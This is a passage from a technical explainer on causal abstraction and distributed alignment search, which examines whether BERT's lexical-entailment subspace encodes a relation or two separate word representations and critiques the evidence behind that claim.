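Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, gave the method a formal basis and applied it to a longer algorithm. Their example was a network that adds three numbers, which might add the first two, store the sum, and then add the third. If so, with 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, replacing the vector that supposedly stores 1 + 2 with the one that stores 4 + 5 should make the network answer 12 (9 + 3). If such predictions hold for all inputs and for each variable of the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of changing the network's parts.

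They also built a small network to show how a probe can mislead. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and a last one holds the total. Only the unit with the total connects to the output. A probe can read the partial sum perfectly from the first unit, but swapping that unit's value does not change the output.

Their main experiment used MQNLI, a dataset of artificial sentences with words like "every", "no" and "not every", along with optional adjectives, adverbs and negation. An algorithm labels each pair of sentences by comparing matching words in the premise and hypothesis, then combining the results into relations between larger and larger phrases until it reaches the full sentences. BERT scored 88.5 per cent on the hardest version of the test, while an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, scored 46.3 per cent.

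Geiger and colleagues selected 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and swapped vectors between all 1 million ordered pairs. They repeated this for 14 intermediate variables of the algorithm and 11 layers of BERT. For each variable they tried the vectors above the relevant words, and in BERT also those above [CLS] and the separator tokens. They looked for the largest clique with at least one swap that should change the label. For almost every variable, BERT followed the algorithm on a sizeable subset of examples, while the LSTM's subsets were much smaller.

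One variable is the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, each of which has an adjective and a noun. Probes could predict this relation from nearly every location, but swaps worked well at only a few. The best location for swaps was in layer 4, above the premise's adjective.

The stored-word objection is weaker here. Suppose both object phrases are "odd idea" in the base and "silly book" in the source. The relation is the same in each, so the algorithm predicts that a swap will leave the label unchanged. If the vector above the premise's adjective stored only that adjective, the model would compare "silly idea" with "odd idea" after the swap, and the label could change. Successful swaps of this kind would support a stored relation over a stored word, although the number of them in a subset can't be determined from its size alone.

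But the result transfers poorly to "dog" and "animal", because MQNLI counts any two different nouns as unrelated, so BERT only had to recognise whether the nouns were the same. Entailment between object phrases comes from adjectives, as when "odd idea" entails "idea". Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT directly on the relation between each pair of matching phrases. Without those extra examples, its test score fell to 54.5 per cent. This explicit training on phrase relations makes it less surprising that BERT contains a record of them.

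### Keeping only the relation's directions

Deleting information is a cruder intervention than swapping it, because we can predict only that performance will fall, not which label the network will give. Even when Rozanova and colleagues deleted the entailment label itself from the last [CLS] vector, four of their five networks lost less than two points of accuracy, though the fifth lost 16.5. Two of the four were BERT networks that had labelled only about half of the test sentences correctly before the deletion, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

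Rozanova and colleagues then reversed the procedure. They kept only a few of the directions that the probes had selected, deleted everything else, and gradually added more of the selected directions back. Accuracy rose quickly with the directions for the word relation, almost as quickly as with those for the entailment label. With the directions for whether the sentence reverses entailment, it rose barely faster than with random ones.

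As few as three of the random directions used for comparison sometimes restored a network's original accuracy, but other random choices did far worse. Accuracy rose more steadily with the word-relation directions, which is better evidence that the final classifier uses something in them.

That something need not be the relation between the words. The final classifier can't reverse the relation where a sentence requires it, so the relation alone could not reliably produce the right label, except for unrelated pairs, which are never entailments. Rozanova and colleagues warn that directions chosen by a probe may include correlated features. In the last [CLS] vector, these could include the entailment label.

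## How was a lexical entailment variable found in BERT?

In 2023 Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding a part of a vector to swap on its own. DAS searches directions that combine neurons (the individual numbers in the vector) as well as groups of neurons, because a network can spread one piece of information over many neurons and use each neuron for several pieces.

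### A network with two neurons

Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a network small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs, *p* and *q*, are each 1 for true or 0 for false, and it should answer "true" only if both are true. Its two neurons compute:

*h*₁ = cos 20° × *p* − sin 20° × *q*

*h*₂ = sin 20° × *p* + cos 20° × *q*

The output is *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8, and a value above zero means "true". If we plot both pairs as points on a plane, the neurons' values (*h*₁, *h*₂) are the inputs (*p*, *q*) rotated by 20 degrees.

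| *p*, *q* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

All four answers are correct. An obvious hypothesis is that the first neuron stores *p*, the second stores *q*, and the output computes whether both are true.

To test whether the first neuron stores *p*, we can use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If it does, giving it the source's value should change *p* to 1. Since *q* is already 1 in the base, the network should output "true". But the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". The swap failed because the second neuron also depends on *p* and still has its value for *p* = 0.

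The swap works if we undo the rotation first:

1. Rotate both vectors back by 20 degrees. The base's vector (−0.34, 0.94) becomes (0, 1), and the source's vector (0.60, 1.28) becomes (1, 1).
2. Replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (1, 1).
3. Rotate the result forward by 20 degrees, which gives (0.60, 1.28).
4. Compute the output, 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which means "true".

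So the network does store *p* and *q* separately, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons.

### Swapping a subspace

The [CLS] vector in BERT has 768 coordinates, so the rotation is a 768 × 768 matrix, *R*. It changes the axes but preserves lengths and angles, and its inverse, *R*⁻¹, undoes it exactly, so no information is lost.

Let *b* be the base's vector and *s* the source's, and suppose that *k* of the rotated coordinates make up the subspace to be swapped. Let *P* keep those *k* coordinates and set the others to zero, and let *Q* do the opposite. The distributed interchange intervention replaces *b* with:

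*R*⁻¹(*QRb* + *PRs*)

The term *QRb* contains the base's coordinates outside the subspace, and *PRs* contains the source's coordinates inside it. After *R*⁻¹ restores the original axes, the remaining layers process the new vector as usual.

To swap two variables, we give each its own *k* coordinates and its own source:

*R*⁻¹(*QRb* + *P*₁*Rs*₁ + *P*₂*Rs*₂)

With INFER, for instance, *s*₁ could supply the relation between the words and *s*₂ the presence of "not".

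Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, use a shorter formula for a single variable:

*b* + *BB*ᵀ(*s* − *b*)

The columns of *B* are the *k* directions of the subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Multiplying by *BB*ᵀ keeps the part of the difference between *s* and *b* that lies along those directions. In the two-neuron network, the direction for *p* is (0.94, 0.34). The base and source above differ only in *p*, and their vectors differ by (0.94, 0.34), so the swap carries over the whole difference.

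### Learning the rotation

The two-neuron network's weights reveal the correct rotation, but BERT's weights don't reveal theirs so readily. DAS therefore learns the rotation by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. Researchers first choose an algorithm, a vector to search and the number of dimensions for each variable. For INFER's *lexrel*, each training step then works as follows:

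1. Run INFER on a base with *lexrel* taken from a source, and record the label *y*.
2. Run BERT on the same base with the current subspace taken from the same source, and record the probability it gives to *y*.
3. Adjust *R* slightly to raise that probability.

In full, DAS looks for the *R* that minimises this sum over the training pairs:

Σ −log *p*(*y* | *b*, *s*, *R*)

Each term is close to zero when BERT gives *y* a probability close to 1, and grows as that probability falls. Training changes only the choice of directions. BERT's weights stay frozen, so training cannot make BERT more like INFER.

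DAS selects directions that change BERT's answer in the right way when the source's values along them replace the base's, so it can't benefit from information that the later layers don't use. A probe can, because its directions only have to predict the relation.

DAS is still a standard method for finding such variables. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared it with other methods on an interpretability benchmark, and DAS was the best at locating an algorithm's variables. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn to split a network's vectors into many components without a hypothesised algorithm, did no better than plain neurons.

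A rotation can still miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Geiger and colleagues suggested that some variables might need a nonlinear transformation instead. In the *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods with nonlinear components located variables substantially better.

### How to read the accuracy of swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how well the chosen subspace plays the part of the algorithm's variable:

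IIA = swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree ÷ all swaps

The formal definition covers every combination of base and source, but with a large dataset researchers use a sample.

The two-neuron network has only 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Swapping *p* in the rotated vector gives the right answer for all of them, so the IIA is 1.00. Swapping the unrotated first neuron fails only for the pair in the example above, so its IIA is 15/16, or 0.94. This score is weaker support than it looks for the false hypothesis that the first neuron stores only *p*, because the answer should stay the same in 12 of the 16 pairs, and an intervention that did nothing would score 0.75.

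An IIA score therefore means little without a baseline. On MoNLI, where the two word relations are equally common, a swap with no effect would give a score of about 0.5.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured a random-rotation baseline in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. At one location, the IIA was 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with the random one. For two other hypothesised algorithms, the random rotation scored about 0.60, because under those algorithms the swaps should change the answer less often.

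Scores between the baseline and 1.00 are harder to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to evaluate a logical formula of the form "(*A* and *B*) or *C*". DAS found a subspace that matched the formula's value with an IIA of about 0.78. The swaps worked well mostly among inputs where "*A* and *B*" was false. On those inputs the formula's value equals *C*, so a feature that tracks only *C* can appear to represent the whole formula.

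### The search in BERT

Geiger and colleagues took a BERT model that others had fine-tuned on MNLI and fine-tuned it further on MoNLI. They reported drawing 10,000 examples from MoNLI, more than it contains, so the sample presumably included repeats. The resulting model, which was different from the BERT in their 2020 experiments, made no errors on MoNLI, so ordinary mistakes could not lower the IIA.

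They searched only the [CLS] vector, in layers 7, 9 and 11. Rotating the vectors of all the tokens together would have required a matrix with about 15.4 billion entries. For each variable, they tried subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions, a twelfth to a third of the vector's dimensions.

One set of searches used 10,000 training swaps to look for *lexrel* alone. Another used 24,000 to look for *lexrel* and the presence of "not" in separate subspaces. Some swaps in the joint search replaced both variables, each from its own source, and others replaced only one. The table shows the IIA for each search.

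| Variables | Dimensions for each variable | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 64 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Entailment | 128 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Entailment | 256 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Entailment and negation | 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Entailment and negation | 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Entailment and negation | 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps that DAS trained on. In 2026, Doan and colleagues used a stricter procedure that tested on held-out events, averaged the IIA over three runs, and reported the lowest average across several kinds of test.

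In layer 9, swapping 64 dimensions was enough to make BERT's output follow the source's word relation. The procedure did not specify which directions DAS should use, and the three sizes gave the same result. The joint search needed 256 dimensions for each variable to reach 1.00. That swap can replace 512 of the 768 dimensions, which leaves much less of the base's vector unchanged.

Layer 7 gave much lower joint scores, possibly because the swap changes only the [CLS] vector. The base's other tokens keep their own vectors, so attention in later layers can still bring information about the base's "not" into the [CLS] vector. If most information about negation reaches [CLS] after layer 7, replacing part of its vector at that layer can have little effect.

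The joint scores fell again in layer 11, perhaps because BERT had begun to combine the two variables into a label. But the score for entailment alone still reached 1.00 there, so later layers could apparently change how the relation affected the answer. IIA measures how often each swap worked, but it can't confirm either explanation.

### Searching without a rotation

To find out whether the rotation was necessary, Geiger and colleagues also swapped blocks of neighbouring neurons without rotating them. The highest IIA among the blocks they tried was 0.64 for entailment alone and 0.60 for entailment with negation.

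This search tried blocks at only five starting positions (0, 64, 128, 256 and 512). Neighbouring neurons have no special connection, so a useful group could easily be scattered across the vector. But Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing every way to choose 32 neurons from 768 would take 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds, whereas DAS took 1,105 seconds for one layer.

The reported scores may also contain an error. All nine numbers in the row for this search appear in the same order in the results for a different network trained on an unrelated task. Two separate experiments are unlikely to produce nine identical scores, so someone may have copied the row by mistake.

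A second baseline matched each direction of the learned rotation to a single neuron. It paired the direction and neuron whose entry in the rotation matrix had the largest absolute value, excluded both, and repeated this with the remaining entries. Swapping the matched neurons gave an IIA of 0.47 for entailment and 0.51 for entailment with negation, about the same as a swap with no effect.

This is good evidence that the subspaces DAS found do not correspond to small groups of individual neurons. But the procedure only tested neurons chosen for their resemblance to the learned directions, so another group might still work. A fairer comparison would have used training to select the best neurons, just as DAS used training to find the rotation.

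### What perfect accuracy establishes

An IIA of 1.00 means that swapping the subspace transfers the source's word relation to the base, at least in the swaps tested. For example, after a swap from "pug, dog" into "tree, elm", BERT answers as if the base's relation were "forward", and it still reverses that relation if the base contains "not".

The subspace therefore can't contain only the source's final label. That label would give the wrong answer whenever only one of the two inputs contains "not", as in about half of MoNLI's pairs, so the IIA would be about 0.5. The joint result in layer 9 is further evidence, because those swaps can take the relation from one source and the presence of "not" from another.

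Whether the subspace contains only the relation is a separate question. Wu and colleagues wrote that an IIA of 100 per cent identifies a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". For the swap from "pug, dog" into "tree, elm", all three readings predict the same answer:

| Reading | What the swap puts into the base | What later layers do | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
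| Single-relation | "forward" | use the relation as it is | forward |
| Word-pair | "pug"; "dog" | compare the words | forward |
| Generality | very specific; fairly specific | compare the degrees of generality | forward |

The 2020 swaps had one advantage here, because swapping in a single stored word could leave BERT with a mismatched pair and lead to a wrong answer. A subspace of the [CLS] vector can contain both of the source's words. Swapping that subspace then transfers a matching pair, so BERT gives the right answer even if it has not yet computed the relation.

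Extra information in the subspace is hard to detect with MoNLI because BERT outputs only a label, which would not show whether "pug" and "dog" had moved along with their relation. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark about facts such as a city's country and language, separately scores whether the intended attribute changes and whether the others stay the same. A subspace that DAS learned for a city's country also affected the city's language. A comparable test for BERT would need a second task whose answer depended on the particular words.

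The size of the subspaces leaves the question open too. A relation with two values needs only one dimension, but the smallest subspace in the BERT experiment had 64, so it could hold a lot of information about the words. Some recent work uses a single dimension, including *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

A perfect result with one dimension would have made it much less likely that the swap transferred both words in full. But it would still have been compatible with the generality reading, since the difference in generality between the two words can be stored as one number.

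Better controls can rule out some alternative explanations. Doan and colleagues gave language models pairs of sentences such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA", and looked for a variable that records whether both are affirmative or both negative. They warned that a subspace could produce the predicted answers because it carried the source's label or some other correlated feature.

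One control uses a source in which both sentences have switched between affirmative and negative. The relation between them stays the same, so the swap should leave the answer unchanged. This test would rule out a subspace that recorded only whether one sentence was negative, but not one that recorded this for each sentence separately, because later layers could still compare the two.

BERT's entailment subspace could likewise hold either a single feature for the relation or representations of the two words. To look for the word representations, Geiger and colleagues kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one within the subspace.

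## Does the entailment variable split into two words?

Geiger and colleagues found a subspace of the layer 9 [CLS] vector that behaves like *lexrel*. They used the second search to test whether half of that subspace represents one of the two words. If it does, copying the value of that half from a source input to a base input should change one word of the base's pair and leave the other unchanged.

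### A search inside the subspace

The second search uses DAS again, but in a smaller space. Take the smallest subspace, which has 64 dimensions. The first rotation turns the [CLS] vector into 768 new coordinates, and 64 of them make up the subspace. Let *u* be those 64 numbers for the base and *v* the same 64 for the source. A second rotation, *T*, acts only on these numbers, and the swap moves half of the coordinates that it produces:

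*T*⁻¹(*QTu* + *PTv*)

Here *P* keeps the 32 coordinates that come from the source, and *Q* keeps the 32 that stay with the base. The 704 coordinates outside the subspace also keep the base's values. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Choose a base, and a source that contains a new hypothesis word.
2. Work out the label the base would have if the new word replaced its own hypothesis word.
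3. Run BERT on the base with half of the subspace from the source, and record the probability it gives to that label.
4. Adjust *T* slightly to raise that probability.

BERT's weights and the first rotation stay frozen, so the search can't wander off to another part of the vector.

Step 2 now replaces INFER as the source of the label with an algorithm that stores one word as its only intermediate variable and does the whole comparison in its last step. In the paper's main text, this word is the premise word, but in the appendix on training data, it is the hypothesis word.

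For the new word, Geiger's team sampled only hypernyms and hyponyms of the premise word. A word chosen at random would often be neither, as with "car" and "tree", and the base would then have no correct label. The team then put the words into sentence frames from the training data, such as "a man is talking to someone in a ...".

For comparison, they also searched the whole [CLS] vector for the same word, not just the entailment subspace. The table shows the IIA for both searches. The last column is for the whole-vector search, which moves half the number of dimensions listed in the first column.

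| Dimensions | Whole vector, layer 7 | Whole vector, layer 9 | Whole vector, layer 11 | Half of the entailment subspace, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 256 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Swapping individual neurons matched to the learned directions scored 0.50 for this algorithm, so 0.97 is far above what an ineffective swap would give.

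The search within the 128-dimensional entailment subspace reached 0.97, while the search of the whole vector reached only 0.94. This is odd, because any 64 dimensions available to the narrower search were also available to the wider one. Perhaps the first rotation gave the narrower search a better starting point. Either way, DAS does not always find the best subspace, so when it finds nothing, a suitable subspace may still exist.

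Geiger and colleagues concluded that what appears to be a representation of lexical entailment is a "data structure" containing representations of the two words, not an encoding of their relation. A data structure in programming groups several values, as a record does when it has one field for the premise word and another for the hypothesis word. The relation can be worked out from these two fields, even though the record has no field for the relation itself.

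### Where a word and a relation give different answers

Suppose the base has "animal" as its premise word and "cat" as its hypothesis word, and the source has "pug" and "dog". Neither input contains "not". The base's label is neutral, because an animal need not be a cat, and the source's label is entailment.

If the whole subspace moves from source to base, every reading again predicts that BERT will answer "entailment". If only the half with the hypothesis word moves, BERT is left with "animal, dog", and the answer should be "neutral". On the single-relation reading, the subspace contains no hypothesis word to move. If the half that moves carries the relation, BERT will wrongly answer "entailment". If it carries nothing that later layers use, BERT will keep its original answer, "neutral", which is correct only by accident.

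A different pair of examples avoids that coincidence. Let the base be "dog, animal" and the source "Labrador, retriever", both with the relation "forward". Moving the source's hypothesis word into the base gives "dog, retriever", which is neutral, whereas moving the relation or moving nothing keeps the answer at entailment.

| Base | Source | If the half carries the hypothesis word | If it carries the relation | If it carries nothing |
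|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal, cat | pug, dog | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| dog, animal | Labrador, retriever | neutral | entailment | entailment |

The word-pair reading predicts both the perfect score for the whole subspace and the high score, 0.97, for half of it. The single-relation reading predicts only the score for the whole subspace, because a value like "forward" has no part that stands for "dog". How much the 0.97 counts against the single-relation reading depends on how many of the swaps resembled those in the table. If the source pairs the new word with the base's own premise word, moving the word and moving the relation give the same label, so the swap can't distinguish the two readings.

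Together, the two results also locate the premise word, which the second search did not look for. Suppose the subspace held only the hypothesis word, and later layers got the premise word from somewhere else. If the whole subspace were moved from "pug, dog" into "animal, cat", BERT would then compare "animal" with "dog" and answer "neutral", where INFER predicts "entailment". An IIA of 1.00 rules out such errors. So if half of the subspace carries the hypothesis word, the part that the second swap leaves unchanged must carry the premise word.

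The generality reading also explains both results. "Dog" is less general than "animal", and "retriever" is less general than "dog", so moving only a degree of generality would produce the same labels as moving a word. The half-subspace swaps are better evidence for two separate items than for one relation, but each item could be less than a full word representation, such as a degree of generality.

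### How one vector can hold two words in order

The word-pair reading requires a single vector to represent two words and preserve which is which. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network could do this. The simplest is to add the two words' vectors, but the sum is the same in either order. In the paper's example, a duck perched on a capybara would have the same representation as a capybara perched on a duck.

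The same thing happens to "pug" and "dog". If each word has two numbers, one for how general it is and one for its subject, "pug" could be (1, 1) and "dog" (2, 1). The sum is (3, 2) for both "pug, dog" and "dog, pug", although their relations are opposite.

A vector with four numbers can represent the two words separately. If the first two numbers represent the premise word and the last two represent the hypothesis word, "pug, dog" becomes (1, 1, 2, 1) and "dog, pug" becomes (2, 1, 1, 1). Replacing the last two numbers changes only the hypothesis word. A rotation would spread both words over all four numbers, but DAS could undo the rotation.

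Wattenberg and Viégas give the general form. If *x* and *y* are the vectors of the two words, and *A* and *B* are two different fixed matrices, the pair becomes:

*r* = *Ax* + *By*

Each matrix writes its word into a "slot". When the matrices map the two words to nearly perpendicular directions, a later layer can read a feature of the premise word by measuring how far *r* extends along the direction *A* maps that feature to, with little interference from the hypothesis word. But *r* then has to hold twice as many features, so the readings are less exact.

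A representation can preserve the order of two words without giving each word its own slot. If *A* reverses the sign of *x* and *B* leaves *y* unchanged, the result is the difference *y* − *x*, which is (1, 0) for "pug, dog" and (−1, 0) for "dog, pug". But "dog, animal" also gives (1, 0), so nobody could recover "pug" from the difference. The half-subspace swap can work as the word-pair reading says only if the two slots lie in directions that a rotation can separate.

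Wattenberg and Viégas point out that slots may overlap, with no clear geometric boundary between them. If BERT's representations of the two words overlap a little, moving one would carry over some of the other, which could be one reason the second search reached 0.97 and not 1.00.

Another way to keep word order is to multiply every number in one word's vector by every number in the other's. For "pug, dog" the products form the table (2, 1; 2, 1), and for "dog, pug" they form (2, 2; 1, 1). Two vectors of 768 numbers have 589,824 products, so a network would need to compress them. Each product also depends on both words, so in general changing the hypothesis word through any group of products would also affect the premise word. The high score for half of the subspace is some evidence that BERT does not represent the words only as products.

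Attention makes slots a natural arrangement for BERT, because each head multiplies the vectors it reads by its own matrices before adding the result to a token's vector. If one head reads the premise word into the [CLS] vector and another reads the hypothesis word, the sum has roughly the form *Ax* + *By*. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyzes two heads acting in turn. One token's vector then contains the vectors of four tokens and their four positions, each rotated into its own subspace, where a third head could use it. Wattenberg and Viégas call the match between attention and their formula suggestive but inexact. A real network also has nonlinear steps, a single head can pass on only a limited number of dimensions, and two heads need not write in different directions.

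Separate slots do turn up in trained networks. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer network to run 17-line programs. If a program contains the lines *k* = 2, *j* = *k* and *w* = *j*, the network has to trace *w* back through *j* and *k* to 2. Classifiers trained on the vector of the token to the right of the equals sign picked out 10 directions that predict the number and 26 that predict the variable's name. Swapping only the number's directions worked in 92.17 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name's worked in 87.08 per cent. Both items fit into a small part of the vector's 512 dimensions.

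If a vector contains nothing about a pair beyond the two separate items, a sum of one term for each item should reproduce it. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) tests this on 24 combinations of two tokens in a small network. The sum has so many adjustable terms that it would leave only about 57 per cent of the variation unexplained even for vectors with no structure, but the actual unexplained share was orders of magnitude smaller. Each pair's vector was close to the average of what the two tokens would produce alone, so a vector can pass this test without giving each token its own slot.

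Exchanging hypothesis words between two pairs could show whether BERT stores a relation or two separate words. "Pug, dog" and "mammal, animal" are both forward, meaning the premise word entails the hypothesis word. Exchanging their hypothesis words gives "pug, animal", which is forward, and "mammal, dog", which is reverse. If the entailment variable is a sum of single-word terms, its total over the two pairs stays the same, but if it encodes the relation, the total changes because only one pair is still forward. The words in all four pairs are related, so the test would not need mismatched pairs like "pug, tree".

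### A network that stores whether two objects are equal

The paper's other experiment gave the opposite result. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, in the sense that both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists have long used this task to study reasoning about relations. For objects *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, the correct answer is:

(*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*)

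The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and for A, B, C, D, where neither does. It is "false" for A, B, C, C, where only the second pair matches.

Each object was a random list of numbers. The network had three layers with 16 or 32 neurons each and trained on 1.92 million examples. It answered perfectly on objects that were not in its training data, so it could not have done this by memorizing particular objects.

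The obvious algorithm first computes whether *w* equals *x* and whether *y* equals *z*, then compares the two results. The researchers searched for both equalities together and for the left one (*w* = *x*) alone. They also tried an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the first object, *w*. Finally, they froze the rotation for the left equality and searched half of its subspace for *w*, just as they had searched BERT's entailment subspace for a word. These are the scores in the first layer:

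| Neurons | Dimensions for each variable | Both equalities | Left equality | First object, whole layer | First object, half of the left-equality subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

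The left equality reached 0.99, but the search for the first object inside it never rose above 0.51. Each dataset had equal numbers of the two labels, so this is what guessing would score. (Where the equality had only one dimension, the researchers rounded half a dimension up to one.)

A stored equality would fail this search because whether the source's first object matches its own partner doesn't determine whether it would match the second object in the base. Suppose the base is A, B, C, C and the source begins with B, D. Moving the source's first object into the base gives B, B, C, C, so the answer should change from "false" to "true". But if the subspace stores only whether the pair matches, the swap replaces "no match" with "no match", and the answer stays "false".

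A failed search can mean that DAS missed a subspace that exists. It did so in this network. The joint search with 16 neurons and eight dimensions per variable scored 1.00, so there must have been a better subspace for the left equality than the one that scored 0.90. But that search fell short by only 0.10, while the search for the first object found nothing at any size. Searching the whole layer for the first object was no more successful, so confining the search to half a subspace was not the problem. In BERT, the search for the word succeeded both in the whole layer and within the subspace.

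### Why they call equality abstract

Geiger and colleagues describe the equality relation as "entirely abstracted" from the objects. They mean that the network works with whether two objects match, and not with which objects they are. They also built a network by hand that makes this easy to see. Its objects are single numbers, and its first layer computes four values:

- *w* − *x* and *x* − *w*
- *y* − *z* and *z* − *y*

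Negative results become zero. For the input 0.23, 0.23, 0.91, −0.09, the layer contains 0, 0, 1.00, 0. The first two zeros mean that *w* equals *x*. They would be the same if both objects were 0.91, so they don't identify the object. The later layers use these zeros to decide whether the pair matches.

When the objects differ, the hand-built network retains some information about them, because it keeps the difference between their values: 0.91 and −0.09 differ by 1.00, while 0.91 and 0.23 differ by 0.68. The trained network may retain more. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and again got about 50 per cent for the first object, even when they replaced the rotation with a nonlinear transformation. But further tests suggested that the hidden layers encode the object's identity and that the transformation was not powerful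 enough to isolate it.

So "abstract" describes the part of the network's state that a rotation can isolate and that controls the answer. It can't mean that every trace of the objects has gone. A more powerful transformation might move the first object, but the result would be hard to interpret. With their most complex transformations, Sutter and colleagues got more than 80 per cent of swaps to follow the two-equalities algorithm in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

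The contrast with BERT shows that a second rotation does not find an item's identity in every subspace that behaves like a relation. The same procedure scored 0.97 in one case and 0.51 in the other.

### What may happen after layer 9

The two searches may have examined the networks at different stages of computation. In the equality network, the first layer had already compared the objects. Testing equality takes only a subtraction, which works the same way for any object. To compare "pug" with "dog", BERT needs information about those particular words, so the comparison may happen in a later layer.

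On the word-pair reading, any entailment variable has to come after layer 9. BERT must still compare the words and combine the result with the presence of "not" before it produces the final scores. It could do this in layers 10 to 12, or partly in the small nonlinear layer that the standard BERT classifier applies to the last [CLS] vector before computing the scores. It might store the relation as a single value for a layer or two, or it might go from the words to the label within one layer, without storing the relation separately.

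In layer 11, moving the hypothesis word still scored as high as 0.93 in the search of the whole [CLS] vector, slightly below the 0.96 in layer 9. If a relation had completely replaced the words by then, swaps like "Labrador, retriever" into "dog, animal" should have failed, so something specific to each word seems to survive almost to the end, though the relation could be present beside it. Searching for the hypothesis word inside layer 11's own entailment subspace would have tested this more directly, but Geiger and colleagues reported the split only for layer 9.

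## How strong is the evidence for the split?

The claim that BERT's entailment subspace contains two word representations rests on three scores for half of that subspace, one for each size: 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98.

### What the three scores measure

Geiger and colleagues reported the best of three runs, scored on the same swaps that had trained the rotation. A search with enough adjustable numbers can fit its training swaps without finding anything that holds for new ones. Choosing *k* dimensions out of *n* takes *k*(*n* − *k*) adjustable numbers. Choosing 64 dimensions of the whole [CLS] vector therefore takes 45,056, and the search for a word had about 10,000 training swaps. The search inside the smallest entailment subspace had far fewer numbers to adjust, because choosing 32 dimensions out of 64 takes 1,024.

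Overfitting is unlikely to be the main cause of the 0.97. If it were, the search of the whole vector should have scored higher than the narrower search, but it scored lower. Still, reporting the best run hides how much the runs varied. A score on new swaps would have taken little extra work, because Geiger and colleagues had already made 1,000 test swaps for this variable, enough to estimate an accuracy near 0.97 to within about one percentage point. Their appendix plots accuracy on unseen swaps for the searches of the whole vector, but not for the search inside the entailment subspace.

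The results also cover only one of the two words, although Geiger and colleagues concluded that the subspace represents both. The whole subspace's perfect score shows that the other word is in the remaining half only if the tested half carries a word. The tested half could instead carry something else that happens to give the right labels, and nobody reported moving the other half to check.

The main text and the appendix also differ on which word the experiment moved. Geiger's public tutorial, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, works through the equality task, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy for BERT, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which word to move. The discrepancy weakens the argument little, because MoNLI contains every pair in both directions and the two versions of the experiment mirror each other.

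A more important gap is the lack of a random-network control for BERT. This control runs DAS on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about the task. If DAS still finds a subspace with a high score, the score comes from the search and not from the network's training. Geiger and colleagues ran this control only for the equality task. Another useful baseline for the split would be a random half of the entailment subspace, which would show how much the second rotation added.

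The search inside the subspace may also have outscored the search of the whole vector because it started among directions that the first search had selected for carrying the relation. On MoNLI, moving the relation may be enough to get most of the labels right, even if the subspace doesn't store the words.

### When moving a relation looks like moving a word

Geiger and colleagues do not discuss this problem. The argument below follows from how they built the data, and its counts come from the word pairs, not from measurements on BERT.

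Many words in MoNLI are nearly always either the more general or the more specific word in their pair. For example, "animal" is paired with narrower words and "pug" with broader ones. If "animal" is the hypothesis word in the source, the source's relation is therefore "forward". Moving "animal" into a base whose premise word is "dog" also gives "forward", so a swap that moved only the relation would give the same result as one that moved the word.

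The chain "pug", "dog", "animal" is small enough to count every case. It gives six ordered pairs that could be the source. For each, the new hypothesis word can go into a base whose premise word is either of the other two words, which makes 12 combinations.

| Source | Relation moved from the source | Pairs that result from moving the hypothesis word | Cases that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| pug, dog | forward | pug, dog (forward); animal, dog (reverse) | 1 of 2 |
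| animal, dog | reverse | pug, dog (forward); animal, dog (reverse) | 1 of 2 |
| pug, animal | forward | pug, animal (forward); dog, animal (forward) | 2 of 2 |
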